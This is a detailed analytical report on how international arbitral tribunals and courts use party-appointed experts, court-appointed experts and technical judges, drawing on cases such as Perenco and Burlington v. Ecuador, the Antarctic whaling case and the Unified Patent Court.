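The arbitration rules in force since July 2022 (ICSID, 2023) give arbitrators several ways to narrow a technical dispute. They must hold at least one conference with the parties, which they can use to identify undisputed facts and reduce the number of issues. They decide how to examine experts, so they can question opposing experts together. Unless the parties agree otherwise, arbitrators can also appoint their own expert after consulting both sides on the instructions and the fee. The parties can then comment on the expert's report and question the expert.

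Under another rule, only an investment tribunal's secretary may assist the arbitrators in their deliberations, unless the arbitrators decide otherwise and notify the parties. This limits the use of informal experts, whom the law of the sea tribunal has sometimes consulted. A specialist who privately helped the arbitrators weigh the evidence would break the rule.

Many tribunals also follow the International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020), often as guidelines, since the rules bind the parties only if they agree to them. A party-appointed expert has to disclose any relationship with the parties, their lawyers and the arbitrators, describe the instructions received, and explain the method. The arbitrators can order rival experts to meet and record what they agree on, what they still dispute and why. They can also question the experts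 side by side and let them challenge each other, a practice called witness conferencing or, informally, hot-tubbing. An expert is less likely to exaggerate in front of somebody who knows the field, though the format can favour whoever talks more confidently.

A good joint report on damages shows how much each disagreement changes the result. For example, the investor's oil price forecast might add US$80 million and its production forecast another US$50 million. The arbitrators can then settle the disagreements one at a time, but only if the issues are separable. In its dispute with Ecuador, described below, the oil company Perenco argued that the questions about pollution were too closely connected for the arbitrators to choose between the experts on each one, and the arbitrators agreed.

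In 2010, the German arbitrator Klaus Sachs and Nils Schmidt-Ahrendts proposed a compromise. Each side would submit a short list of experts, the arbitrators would pick one from each list, and those two experts would write a joint report for the tribunal. The parties would keep some influence over the choice, but neither expert would work for one side.

### One oilfield, two tribunals

Two arbitrations over the same oil blocks in the Ecuadorian Amazon allow an unusually close comparison of party-appointed and court-appointed experts. Burlington Resources, a subsidiary of the American company ConocoPhillips, and Perenco were partners in Blocks 7 and 21, which Perenco operated. In April 2008 each brought its own ICSID case against Ecuador over a levy on high oil revenues, which Ecuador had raised to 99 per cent, and both later challenged the state's takeover of the blocks. Ecuador counterclaimed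 against both companies for pollution. Perenco suggested that Ecuador pursue the pollution claim in only one of the cases, but Ecuador refused, so two tribunals heard the same claim.

They also heard the same consultants. IEMS, working for Ecuador, tested the soil and then used mapping software to estimate the contamination between its sampling points. GSI Environmental, working for the companies, took more samples around each contaminated spot to find its edges.

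The Burlington arbitrators asked both sides whether they should appoint an expert, and neither side requested one. According to ICSID's *Decision on Counterclaims* (2017), the arbitrators thought they had enough evidence from qualified experts and that the extra delay and cost would be out of proportion to the benefit. Instead, they visited a dozen sites with both sides' consultants over four days in March and April 2015. No one took new samples, but the consultants made a formal declaration and answered questions on camera.

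The visit helped to discredit the IEMS model. At one site the model showed contamination continuing about ten metres past a creek and uphill, although GSI's samples from the far bank met the legal limits. At another, a single sample had led the software to mark about a quarter of the drilling platform as contaminated. The arbitrators rejected the model, but also faulted GSI for dismissing heavy metals other than barium as natural background. They calculated the areas and volumes of soil themselves, one site at a time. For the groundwater claim, they worked through Ecuador's sampling standards to decide how fine a filter the consultants should have used before testing water for metals. In February 2017 they awarded Ecuador US$39.2 million for the environment and another US$2.6 million for neglected equipment.

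The Perenco arbitrators also rejected the IEMS model, but they doubted their ability to do the rest. In an interim decision of August 2015, quoted in ICSID's *Award* (2019), they wrote that each side's experts had "crossed the boundary between professional objective analysis and party representation". GSI hadn't tested every site that IEMS had, and at some sites the two firms had sampled at different depths. The arbitrators acknowledged that Ecuador had the burden of proof and that their doubts might justify dismissing the claim. But they were satisfied that Perenco was probably liable for some damage, and they decided to find out how much.

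The arbitrators first urged the parties to settle. When that failed, the parties jointly interviewed candidates and proposed Scott MacDonald of the consultancy Ramboll, whom the arbitrators appointed in July 2016. MacDonald could test only the sites that the parties' consultants had already sampled. The parties discussed his plans with him, watched the fieldwork and took their own portions of the groundwater samples. After he reported in December 2018, they filed comments and cross-examined him over two days.

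MacDonald put the cost of cleaning up the contamination he had measured at US$159.9 million. The arbitrators thought it inappropriate to second-guess his technical judgments, but they decided themselves who had caused the pollution. Other companies had worked the blocks before Perenco, and a state company had taken over in 2009. Barium comes from drilling, so the arbitrators attributed it to whoever had drilled the well. They attributed waste pits to the companies that had built or used them. Where spills from different periods had probably mixed, they divided the cost according to years of operation. They added US$7.7 million for places that MacDonald had overlooked or could not sample. Perenco's share came to US$93.6 million. After subtracting what Burlington had already paid, they ordered Perenco to pay US$54.4 million.

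| | Burlington | Perenco |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador filed its counterclaim | January 2011 | December 2011 |
| Ecuador's claim for pollution | about US$2.8 billion | about US$2.5 billion |
| What the company admitted | about US$1.1 million | no more than US$10 million |
| How the arbitrators established the facts | Parties' experts, a site visit and their own calculations | A court-appointed expert with new samples |
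| Final decision | February 2017 | September 2019 |
| Damages for pollution | US$39.2 million | US$93.6 million, of which Burlington had paid US$39.2 million |

The Perenco figure in the third row comes from *Substantial damages awarded to Perenco for FET breach and expropriation* (2019), published by IISD, a research institute that follows investment cases. Both tribunals awarded Ecuador less than 4 per cent of what it asked for, and at least nine times what the companies had admitted.

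The difference between the two awards is harder to interpret, because MacDonald found larger contaminated areas and more defective waste pits than the Burlington arbitrators had, but he also used higher clean-up prices, and the two tribunals read parts of Ecuadorian law differently. The higher figure is still probably the better estimate of the damage, because it is based on about a thousand new samples that neither side had paid for alone. The Burlington arbitrators could not fill gaps in the data.

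MacDonald and his team cost US$5.2 million, nearly twice the arbitrators' own fees, and four years passed between the interim decision and the award. Perenco caused some of that delay by trying twice to have the counterclaim dismissed. The arbitrators could also have saved time by appointing an expert at the start. They complained that the rival consultants had been "shooting at different targets". An early order on which legal limits to apply and where to sample would have prevented much of that mismatch.

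### When arbitrators defer to health regulators

The arbitrators in the oilfield cases were not expected to accept Ecuador's view of the pollution, since Ecuador was asking for money. Disputes over health rules are different because a public agency has usually studied the question before the investor sues. Investment treaties rarely specify how much weight the agency's conclusion should get, so arbitrators have had to work out a standard of review.

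Methanex, a Canadian company, made methanol, an ingredient of the petrol additive MTBE. California banned the additive after it got into groundwater. Methanex claimed about US$970 million from the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement, arguing that the ban's real purpose was to help American ethanol producers. California had relied on a University of California study that went through public hearings and peer review. In their 2005 award, the arbitrators treated that open process as strong evidence that the study was not a political sham. They also heard scientists from both sides under cross-examination and were much more impressed by the US government's experts. Methanex lost and had to pay the government's legal costs.

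The arbitrators in *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010) deferred more explicitly to the national regulator. Chemtura sold lindane, an insecticide that farmers used on canola seed, until Canada's pesticide agency ended that use. The company called the agency's review a pretext for solving a trade problem with the United States. After a Canadian review board criticized parts of the review, the agency did another. The arbitrators held that it wasn't their role "to second-guess the correctness of the science-based decision-making" of specialized national agencies. But they examined whether the agency had acted in good faith, and noted that lindane had worried other governments for decades.

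Philip Morris challenged two Uruguayan tobacco rules. One required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the front and back of each pack. The other allowed only one version of each brand, so that smokers would not mistake a "light" or differently coloured version for a safer one. Over the company's objections, the arbitrators let the World Health Organization, jointly with the secretariat of its tobacco control treaty, and the Pan American Health Organization file written submissions. Both submissions supported the rules as sound public health policy.

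Philip Morris lost in 2016. The arbitrators held that Uruguay did not have to carry out its own studies, because a country with limited resources could rely on the evidence gathered under the tobacco treaty. They decided only whether the single-version rule was reasonable when Uruguay adopted it, not whether it had reduced smoking. One of the three, Gary Born, dissented on that rule. He found no sign that officials had studied it before adopting it. He also thought it was too broad, because it banned versions that misled nobody, and too narrow, because companies could still sell similar cigarettes under different brand names.

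Born had a point about the single-version rule, which was largely Uruguay's own idea and had much less international evidence behind it than large warnings did. The health bodies' submissions gave the arbitrators outside advice at almost no cost, much as the climate panel's reports did for the law of the sea tribunal, but the parties could not cross-examine the people who wrote them. That matters little when an organization is summarizing decades of research on warning labels, but more when it is endorsing a novel rule.

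Arbitrators have not deferred to governments when the record suggested that health was an excuse. In 1995 Canada banned exports of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The ban kept the American company S.D. Myers from taking Canadian waste to its plant in Ohio. In 2000 a tribunal found that Canada had acted mainly to protect its own disposal industry and had no legitimate environmental reason for the ban. The tribunal could reach that conclusion from government documents, without resolving a scientific dispute.

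The approach resembles the one the WTO's Appellate Body settled on in 2008, which is to check whether the government had respectable evidence and reasoned from it sensibly. It suits arbitrators because they can usually tell an open, documented review from a pretext, even if they couldn't have done the review themselves.

### How a discount rate changes an award

Arbitrators have nobody to defer to when they value a business. A state that has unlawfully taken a business normally owes the owner what the business was worth, and the value of an oilfield or a mine depends mostly on the income it would have earned later. The usual method is *discounted cash flow*. An expert forecasts what the business would earn each year, subtracts its costs, and then reduces each year's sum, because money due later is worth less than money now and may never arrive. To find today's value of a sum due in *t* years,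 the expert divides it by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate.

Suppose a mine would cost US$800 million to build and then earn US$100 million a year, after running costs, for 30 years. For simplicity, assume the owner spends the US$800 million at once and the income starts a year later.

| Discount rate | Present value of the income | Value after paying for construction |
|---|---|---|
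| 8% | US$1,126 million | US$326 million |
| 10% | US$943 million | US$143 million |
| 12% | US$806 million | US$6 million |

Raising the discount rate from 8 to 10 per cent removes more than half of the mine's value, and raising it to 12 per cent removes nearly all of it, although the income forecast is the same in every row. Construction costs make the effect larger because the owner pays them early, when discounting hardly reduces them, while the income arrives over decades.

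Experts build up the discount rate from the return on safe investments, the risks of the industry and the risks of the country. Tribunals have disagreed about whether the country's risks should include expropriation. Buyers would pay less for a business in a country with a history of seizing foreign businesses, so if the discount rate includes that risk, the state pays less compensation because of its bad reputation. Two tribunals took opposite views in cases against Venezuela in 2014, within three weeks of each other. In a case brought by the mining company Gold Reserve, the arbitrators left out the risk of expropriation and used a rate of about 10 per cent. In a case brought by subsidiaries of ExxonMobil, they included it and used 18 per cent. The projects also differed in other ways, and an annulment committee later struck out part of the ExxonMobil award for a different reason. The experts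 could not have settled whether to include the risk, because that depends on what the state ought to pay for.

### A mine that nobody had built

Arbitrators used to avoid discounted cash flow for businesses with no record of earnings. In 2000 a tribunal held that Mexico had expropriated a hazardous waste landfill that the American company Metalclad had built but never operated. The tribunal refused to estimate future profits and awarded about US$16.7 million, based on what the company had spent.

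In *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan*, the arbitrators reached the opposite result. Tethyan, a joint venture of the mining companies Barrick Gold and Antofagasta, had explored a copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq, in Balochistan province, and prepared a detailed feasibility study. In 2011 the provincial government refused it a mining lease. The company had spent at most a few hundred million dollars and had not started building the mine. Its valuation expert valued the lost project at about US$8.5 billion, while Pakistan argued that any forecast of its profits was too speculative. In July 2019 the arbitrators awarded US$4.1 billion. With interest and costs, the total was almost US$6 billion, about the size of the loan the International Monetary Fund had approved earlier that month to rescue Pakistan's economy.

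Tethyan's expert first lowered the forecasts of copper and gold prices to allow for market risk, then discounted the resulting income at a rate close to the return on safe government debt. Economists regard this as a respectable method, and it is less crude than using one discount rate to cover every risk. But the mine was supposed to run for more than fifty years, and a low rate leaves a good deal of value in the distant decades. At 3 per cent, US$100 million due in 30 years is worth about US$41 million today, against US$10 million at 8 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the price forecasts allow for enough risk, which lawyers will find harder to examine than the choice between discount rates of 8 and 10 per cent.

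The arbitrators could defend their decision by pointing out that copper and gold have deep world markets and that the feasibility study was unusually thorough. Awarding only past spending would also let a state wait for a company to find a valuable deposit, then take it for the price of the exploration. Still, the company was awarded many times what it had risked, for a mine that might have run into delays, cost overruns or local opposition. Discounting can account for such problems only on average, and no later production figures will show whether the forecast was right. Pakistan never paid the full sum, because the parties settled.

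### Are the experts just advocates?

A 2015 study by the accounting firm PwC, which itself supplies damages experts, covered nearly a hundred published awards. On average, tribunals awarded a little over a third of the sum claimed, while the respondents' experts had put the damages at about an eighth. A 2007 study of investment treaty cases by the law professor Susan Franck found an average claim of about US$343 million and an average award of about US$10 million. Franck's average award includes cases in which the investor won nothing, so it is weaker evidence of how arbitrators treat rival valuations.

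Perenco's main claim fits PwC's pattern. The company asked for US$1.42 billion, while Ecuador's valuation experts concluded that Perenco had suffered no loss and owed Ecuador money. The arbitrators awarded US$448.8 million, using a 12 per cent discount rate and a model they assembled from parts of both sides' work.

The award was much lower than Perenco's claim mainly for a legal reason, not because the arbitrators simply split the difference. Perenco had assumed that the state would have extended its contract for Block 7, but the arbitrators compensated it only for losing the chance of an extension, which they valued at US$25 million. Ecuador's experts had based their figure partly on assumptions that its lawyers told them to make and that the arbitrators later rejected. The arbitrators did not call either side's valuation experts dishonest, and said that both had helped them in the end.

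Much of the gap between rival valuations may therefore come from the lawyers' instructions. Arbitrators can easily address this by requiring each expert to calculate damages using the other side's assumptions as well, or by deciding the disputed assumptions first and asking for calculations afterwards.

The environmental consultants in the same case fared much worse. The arbitrators wrote that Ecuador's could be accused of "gold-bricking" the claim and Perenco's of "lead-bricking" it, because Perenco's found reasons at every turn to ignore or reduce the company's liability. Critics of party-appointed experts say this is to be expected of people whose next job depends on satisfying a client. The standard reply is that cross-examination exposes such experts, as it did in the Burlington case. The company's lawyer asked the IEMS project manager whether a 50 per cent margin of error would be acceptable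 in a US$2.6 billion estimate, and he replied, "Honestly, I don't know if it's acceptable or not acceptable." He also conceded that IEMS had done no quantitative analysis of how reliable its work was.

But the Perenco arbitrators heard the same firms, found both of them partisan, and still could not tell how much of the soil needed cleaning. Cross-examination can discredit a bad method, but it can't provide soil samples that neither side took. It also depends on the opposing side having an expert good enough to find the weak points, which a small state or company may not be able to afford.

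Arbitrators could do more to discourage partisan experts without new rules. Swinehart points out that existing agreements give international judges and arbitrators enough discretion to test an expert's reliability and explain the result. Arbitrators can also make a party pay for its own partisan experts, even if it wins. The Perenco arbitrators ordered each side to bear the cost of its own environmental experts, including Ecuador, which had won on the pollution claim.

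## Do court-appointed experts or technically trained judges do better?

Court-appointed experts do best when judges need a measurement that a neutral specialist can take, as the Perenco arbitrators' expert did with soil samples. They do less well when the judges need an estimate and the records are poor. Technically trained judges who vote can follow a technical argument without help, but nobody can cross-examine them.

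Much of the evidence comes from two courts outside the four forums. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states in every field of international law and has tried most ways of using experts. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and covers most of the European Union, has engineers, chemists and biologists among its judges.

### Scientists as advocates

In May 2006 Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills planned for the bank of the river between them, according to the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). One mill was running by the time of the hearings, and the judges had to decide whether its waste was polluting the river. Both governments filed large quantities of conflicting data. Some scientists addressed the judges as members of the legal teams, so nobody could cross-examine them.

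In April 2010 the majority held that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but found no conclusive evidence that it had broken its duty to protect the river. The judges had weighed the data themselves, which they regarded as their responsibility.

Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented, calling the majority's handling of the science "methodologically flawed" (*Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, 2010). They thought the court could not tell whether Argentina was right, because it had neither appointed its own experts nor heard the parties' experts under cross-examination. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf also wanted an expert, arguing that a court-ordered report would give the parties more confidence in the judges' assessment of the facts (*Declaration of Judge Yusuf*).

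Judge Kenneth Keith, who voted with the majority, thought the parties' disagreement about the science was not serious enough to require an expert. That might be a good reason, but a finding of "no conclusive evidence" is only as reliable as the judges' reading of the data. A specialist in river monitoring could have told them whether the measurements would have detected serious pollution.

### What cross-examination added

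The judges in Pulp Mills told governments to present their scientists as experts in future. Australia and Japan did so in 2013, in Australia's case against Japan's Antarctic whaling programme. The whaling convention allows governments to license killing whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Australia argued that Japan's research was a cover for commercial whaling.

The experts filed written opinions, and then the opposing lawyers and the judges questioned them. *Reappraising The Role of Experts in Recent Cases* (Devaney, 2021) describes how Justin Gleeson, for Australia, spent an hour questioning Japan's expert, the Norwegian professor Lars Walløe, who had repeatedly called himself independent. Gleeson pointed out that Japan had given Walløe its highest honour for a foreign civilian, and that Walløe had long worked with Japanese scientists on parts of the programme's design. Walløe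 replied that he was at least more independent than Nick Gales, one of Australia's experts, which was a fair point because Gales was chief scientist of the Australian government's Antarctic programme.

Walløe's evidence on substance mattered more to the result. He told the judges that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they decided the number of whales to kill. The judges cited this concession in their March 2014 judgment, and sample sizes were central to their reasoning. They found, by 12 votes to 4, that the programme was not for purposes of scientific research, because its design and implementation were not reasonable in relation to its stated aims. An admission by a party's own expert is persuasive because it goes against that party's interest, and the judges would probably not have got it from a lawyer.

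The court did not appoint its own experts in this case. Yusuf (2018) explained in a speech to United Nations delegates, *Le recours à des experts désignés par la Cour*, that the majority had treated the meaning of "scientific research" as a question of treaty interpretation, which is the judges' job. Some judges thought the phrase instead referred to another field of knowledge or to plain fact. The majority's approach resembles the test that the WTO's Appellate Body set in *Continued Suspension*.

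The International Court of Justice has kept using cross-examination. In two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, decided in 2015, it asked the governments to call the scientists whose reports they had filed, and replaced the opening questions from each scientist's own side with a written summary. Party-appointed experts don't always end up disagreeing more. The court also heard experts in a dispute between Chile and Bolivia over the Silala river, and by the 2022 judgment the two governments agreed on so much of the science and the law that the judges found most of the claims no longer needed a ruling.

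### How closely the court followed its own experts

By Yusuf's count, the court had used its power to appoint experts four times by 2018, and two of those were in the Corfu Channel case of the 1940s. The second time, Albania had stopped taking part, and the judges wanted experts to check Britain's figures for the ships it had lost. The experts valued one destroyer slightly higher than Britain had, so the judges awarded the sum Britain claimed. In the Gulf of Maine case in 1984, Canada and the United States jointly nominated an expert, who only helped the judges plot the boundary on charts.

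The fourth appointment tested the method in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over where their land border met the Caribbean, which also determined where their maritime boundary began. The coast there is a shifting mixture of sandspit, lagoon and river mouth, and neither government had given the judges enough detail. In 2016 the court proposed sending experts. Costa Rica welcomed the idea, while Nicaragua thought a visit was unnecessary but promised to help.

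The court chose two geographers, Eric Fouache and Francisco Gutiérrez, and asked them four questions, including where the right bank of the river met the sea at low water and how much the area was likely to change. They visited in December 2016 and March 2017 to see the coast in both the wet and dry seasons. Devaney notes that their 92-page report documented each step with photographs, including a failed search in which the iron rods they pushed into the sand would not go deeper than 50 centimetres. Costa Rica filed comments, but neither government saw a need to question the experts at the hearing.

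The February 2018 judgment followed the report closely. The judges placed the start of the land boundary at the end of the sandspit, where the experts had found that the river met the sea. Because the coast was unstable, they also fixed a point two nautical miles out to sea and joined it to the shore by a line that moves as the shore does. Judge Kirill Gevorgian remarked that the judgment relied heavily on two of the experts' findings. That reliance was reasonable because the experts had answered questions of geography and left the judges to interpret the border treaty.

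On the same day, the court valued environmental damage without appointing an expert. Nicaragua owed Costa Rica compensation for digging channels and felling trees in a protected wetland, and the two governments proposed different ways of valuing the damage. The judges used neither method exclusively and made an "overall assessment". They awarded US$120,000 for the lost environmental goods and services, for which Costa Rica had claimed about US$2.9 million. According to Devaney, Judge Joan Donoghue thought the court had designed this approach to avoid further fact-finding. An expert would have had to show how the figure was calculated, even though a wetland has no single correct price.

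The court did appoint experts in its much larger compensation case, between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. In 2005 it had held Uganda responsible for killings, looting and other violations during its military intervention in Congo between 1998 and 2003. The governments could not agree on compensation, and Congo asked for more than US$11 billion. Uganda opposed the appointment of experts because it thought they would be proving Congo's claim for it. The Maldives made the same objection in the law of the sea case against Mauritius, but in the Congo case the judges overruled it.

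In October 2020 the court appointed four experts, covering deaths, natural resources and property. One of them, Geoffrey Senogles, had warned two years earlier about party-appointed experts becoming entrenched. The four reported within about ten weeks, and both governments questioned them at the hearings in April 2021.

The judges were much more selective with these reports. In February 2022 they awarded US$325 million. Of this, US$60 million was for natural resources, which was close to the estimate of the court's expert, Michael Nest. They put the deaths for which Uganda owed compensation at between 10,000 and 15,000, based on evidence that included a count of people killed directly in the conflict by another of the experts, Henrik Urdal. They did not adopt the epidemiologist Debarati Guha-Sapir's estimate of millions of excess deaths, which includes deaths from hunger and disease and covers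 far more than Uganda's conduct.

The judges then awarded US$225 million for all the harm to people, including deaths, injuries, rape, the use of child soldiers and displacement, without saying how much was for each kind of harm. Because nobody had kept records during the war, experts could only narrow the range of possible death tolls. The judges could still have explained how they got from that range to the sum.

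### The dispute over informal experts

The World Court has also consulted experts informally. Robert Jennings, a former president of the court, wrote in the 1990s that it quite often hired cartographers, hydrographers and other specialists to help judges understand a case, and generally saw no need to tell the parties.

The main argument for the practice is efficiency. A judge who cannot read a hydrographic chart can ask someone at the court, whereas the formal survey of the Caribbean coast took a year from the court's first letter to the final report. Yusuf told the delegates that these people were temporary officials of the court's Registry, not ghosts or experts. They answered individual judges' questions and helped the court put its decisions into precise form. They wrote no reports, so the court had nothing to show the parties. Mohamed Bennouna, another judge, has described them as assistants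 to the Registrar.

Critics object that parties cannot answer advice they never see. Even Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought informal advice might be pardonable on a marginal point. Devaney rejects that exception because only the judges know which points they treated as marginal, and the parties cannot check whether the adviser is biased. Bennouna says an informal adviser's job includes clarifying disputed technical points for judges, and Devaney argues that his description is almost the definition of a court-appointed expert.

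Yusuf's point about reports is unconvincing, because a spoken explanation can change a judge's mind as easily as a written one and leaves no record to check. But a formal appointment every time a judge needs help with a chart would be excessive. As a sensible compromise, the court could publish these specialists' names and the subjects on which they advised, and let the parties respond to any advice that bears on a disputed fact.

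In November 2024, shortly before the World Court's hearings on states' duties over climate change, its judges met scientists who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The meeting was private, but the court announced it publicly, so the governments knew who had advised the judges and roughly on what. Other international judges have been stricter. *Scientific Fact-finding at the International Court of Justice* (2016) quotes a 2012 letter from arbitrators in a dispute between India and Pakistan, who told the parties that their "paramount duty" was to protect the right to be heard and to contradict the other side.

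### Technical judges who vote

That tribunal was hearing the Kishenganga case, about an Indian hydroelectric project, under a 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers. The treaty reserves a seat for an engineer, and the hydrologist Howard Wheater voted alongside lawyers. Technical experts rarely sit as judges in disputes between states, so the Unified Patent Court provides much more evidence about how this arrangement works.

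Its technical judges need a degree and proven expertise in a field of technology, as well as some knowledge of patent litigation. The court assigns them from a pool according to the subject of the patent. The panel's make-up depends on where the case is:

- In the local and regional divisions, which hear most infringement cases, three legal judges sit. They add a technical judge if a party asks for one, or if they decide they need one after hearing the parties. They normally also add one when they decide a counterclaim that the patent is invalid.
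- In the central division, which hears most stand-alone attempts to revoke a patent, two legal judges usually sit with one technical judge.
- On appeal, three legal judges sit, joined in most cases by two technical judges, according to the Unified Patent Court's annual report for 2024.

The technical judge's vote counts as much as any other, except that the presiding judge's vote decides a tie. The parties can still bring their own experts, and the court can appoint one. The court's founding agreement limits a technical judge's use of private knowledge, since a decision on the merits can rest only on material the parties have had a chance to comment on. But deliberations are secret, so the parties have to trust the judges to follow that rule.

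The Unified Patent Court received 494 infringement actions, 415 counterclaims for revocation, 88 stand-alone revocation actions and 91 applications for provisional measures from its launch to the end of 2025 (Schulze, *UPC highly popular with Chinese and US claimants*, 2026). It received another 305 first-instance cases of all kinds in the first seven months of 2026 (Mishcon de Reya, *UPC Update*, 2026) and another 22 infringement actions in August (ip fray, *UPC Roundup (1 week)*, 2026).

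The planners of the Unified Patent Court (UPC) wanted first-instance judgments within about a year. ip fray's *UPC infringement actions average 13 months, 2025 annual report reveals* (2026) gives an average of 398 days for infringement actions, slightly less than the 405 days in the court's first annual report. The average covers only closed cases, so it leaves out slow ones that are still open. Ericsson sued the computer maker ASUSTeK in June 2024, for example, and the court listed the trial for September 2026.

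Technical judges may save some time, because a panel that understands the patent is less likely to need an outside expert. The procedure probably saves more, since the parties have to set out most of their arguments and evidence at the start. A patent case is also narrower than a dispute about a polluted river.

### Can a part-time judge be independent?

Of the Unified Patent Court's first 51 technical judges, 43 were patent attorneys who would sit part-time, according to JUVE Patent's *The UPC will succeed if its part-time judges have space to grow*. The court's founding agreement lets them do other work if it creates no conflict of interest. Critics worried that attorneys paid by patent owners, or by their competitors, would rule on similar companies' patents.

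The Unified Patent Court addressed conflicts of interest in a code of conduct shortly before it opened. The code bars part-time technical judges from representing clients before the court and sets out when they must step aside from a case. The litigator Christof Augenstein complained, in Wolters Kluwer's *'Unfortunate' that rules for judges Unified Patent Court came so late*, that the court had hired people before telling them what the job would mean for their main careers. Managing IP's *Part-time judges threaten UPC integrity* predicted early disputes over less obvious conflicts. Both articles date from around the time the court opened, so they warn of a risk rather than report a biased ruling.

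The strict conflict rules also made it harder to recruit and keep technical judges. Conflicts are most common in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where many patent attorneys have worked for the same large companies. *Life as a technical judge at the UPC* (Schulze, 2025) reported in January 2025 that nine of the court's 75 technical judges had not yet heard a first-instance case. One judge had withdrawn, another had asked to, and some well-known candidates had pulled out after seeing the code. Litigators said it was impossible to combine the role with active litigation or a job at an international firm.

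The Unified Patent Court (UPC) has since brought in more technical judges without private clients. JD Supra's *UPC insights new technical judges* describes a group of 21, mainly from national courts and patent offices. JUVE Patent's *How the UPC has evolved into an established court* puts the pool at 82 judges, with a 2026 budget for the equivalent of 13 full-time posts. That is an average of less than one day a week per judge. Michael Alt, one of the technical judges, thinks they would need to spend about a fifth of their time on cases, handling six to eight a year, to develop a good routine. He suggests offering them fixed hours, part-time or full-time, which would also reduce conflicts of interest.

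WTO panels have had similar trouble finding independent scientists. But a biased judge is more dangerous than a biased expert, because the expert only gives an opinion, which the parties can challenge in public.

### Why courts leave their powers unused

Between the Corfu Channel case and 2016, the World Court appointed an expert only once, to draw the boundary in the Gulf of Maine case. It can also seat assessors, experts who sit with the judges, but has never done so. Article 289 of the law of the sea convention allows experts to sit with the law of the sea tribunal, but the tribunal has never used it either. The model can work, since English judges have long sat with experienced mariners in shipping cases.

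Judges mostly explain their reluctance to appoint experts by the limits of their job. Yusuf said the court should appoint them only when scientific evidence matters to the decision and the parties have not supplied enough of it, because an expert may upset the balance between the parties by helping one of them prove its case. Judges can also often decide a case without settling the scientific question. In a 1997 dispute over dams on the Danube, Hungary argued that an ecological emergency excused it from a treaty with Slovakia. The judges rejected the argument partly because Hungary had helped cause the situation, so they did not have to decide whether the danger was real.

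Yusuf made an exception for the environment and other global commons. In such cases, the court might need its own expert even if the two governments agree on the science, because other people have an interest in the answer.

Scholars give more practical reasons. The World Court has to pay its experts from its own budget, and it had to ask the UN General Assembly to approve the cost of the coastal survey. It cannot force a government to let experts onto its territory, and it has few rules for choosing or questioning them. Devaney also emphasizes the court's deference to the parties. States come to the court by consent, and reformers face the worry that stricter procedures will drive them away. Mbengue (2012), in *Scientific Fact-finding by International Courts and Tribunals*, suggests a deeper discomfort, because judges are used to establishing what is true, while scientists often offer probabilities.

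Deference to the parties explains much of courts' reluctance to appoint experts, but it is a poor reason to do without one. In 2014 Nicaragua asked for a neutral expert in one of its cases with Costa Rica, and Costa Rica thought it unnecessary. Two years later, in the boundary case, the two governments swapped positions. Governments seem to want an expert when they expect the report to help them, so judges can learn little from their objections about whether the court needs one.

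The wording of the rules probably matters too. WTO panels almost always seek expert advice in food safety and plant health disputes, where their rules say they "should", while judges who are merely allowed to appoint experts seldom do. Devaney proposes guidelines under which the World Court would consult the parties about an expert but could appoint one over their objections, and the parties could question the expert. Devaney would also bar scientists who helped write a party's case from testifying as its independent experts. Both changes would be easy to make, and neither needs a new treaty.

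### How thin the comparison is

Only the two Ecuador oilfield cases come close to a controlled comparison. The World Court has appointed experts only five times in almost eighty years, and some of them did little more than check figures or draw a boundary line. The joint expert group in the Land Reclamation case succeeded, but that is only one case.

The patent court has many more cases, but its results are hard to interpret. *2025 UPC Cases And Outcomes* (Gruber, 2026) reports emerging patterns in success rates across the hundreds of cases the court has processed. These rates can't show what technical judges contribute, because the patents and parties differ from panel to panel, and a court that revokes more patents is not necessarily better. Comparing the court's rulings with the European Patent Office's decisions on the same patents would be more informative, though it still wouldn't show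 who was right.

Much of the praise for technical judges comes from people with a stake in the system. *What are Technically Qualified Judges at the Unified Patent Court?*, by Bird & Bird, a law firm with a patent practice, calls them a success story. Switzerland's Federal Patent Court, which also has technical judges, describes its mixed panels as "extremely effective" in its annual report for 2025. Both may well be right, but neither shows that legally trained judges with good experts would have done worse.

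| Model | What it does well | How it fails | Where judges have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party-appointed expert | Each side searches for flaws in the other's evidence, and cross-examination can produce admissions | Experts may favour whoever pays them, and may leave out data that neither side wants | Whaling; most International Criminal Court trials; nearly all investment cases |
| Court-appointed expert | Can take neutral measurements, and the parties can answer the report | Adds time and cost, cannot make up for missing records, and a badly chosen expert can undo a ruling, as in Continued Suspension | The Costa Rica–Nicaragua coast; Congo v. Uganda; WTO food and plant health cases; Perenco |
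| Sitting expert | Is there to help while the judges deliberate | The parties cannot hear or correct the advice | English shipping cases; available but unused at the World Court and, it appears, the law of the sea tribunal |
| Joint expert group | Gives both sides findings they are likely to accept, and can propose a practical remedy | Needs two governments willing to cooperate and a problem that experts can fix | Land Reclamation |
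| Technical judge | Understands the evidence without help and takes part in the whole decision | May have conflicts of interest, cannot be cross-examined, and may sway colleagues in private | Unified Patent Court; Swiss Federal Patent Court; Kishenganga |

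## How long do the cases take, and what slows them down?

In the Perenco arbitration, the arbitrators appointed an expert who spent nearly two and a half years measuring pollution, less than a fifth of the about thirteen years the case lasted. Expert evidence slows international cases, but the parties' requests for more time, the choice of judges and the stages after the first ruling often delay them more.

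### Caseload, time and cost

The forums measure the length of a case from different starting points, so they can't be ranked exactly by speed. The trade figures come from *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020), which compiles data on every dispute from 1995 to July 2020. The costs for the law of the sea tribunal (ITLOS) come from its *Draft budget proposals* (2026). The investment costs are averages from Matthew Hodgson, Yarik Kryvoi and Daniel Hrcka's 2021 study of awards. The medians for ITLOS and the criminal court are calculated from the dates of each case.

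| Forum | Caseload | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
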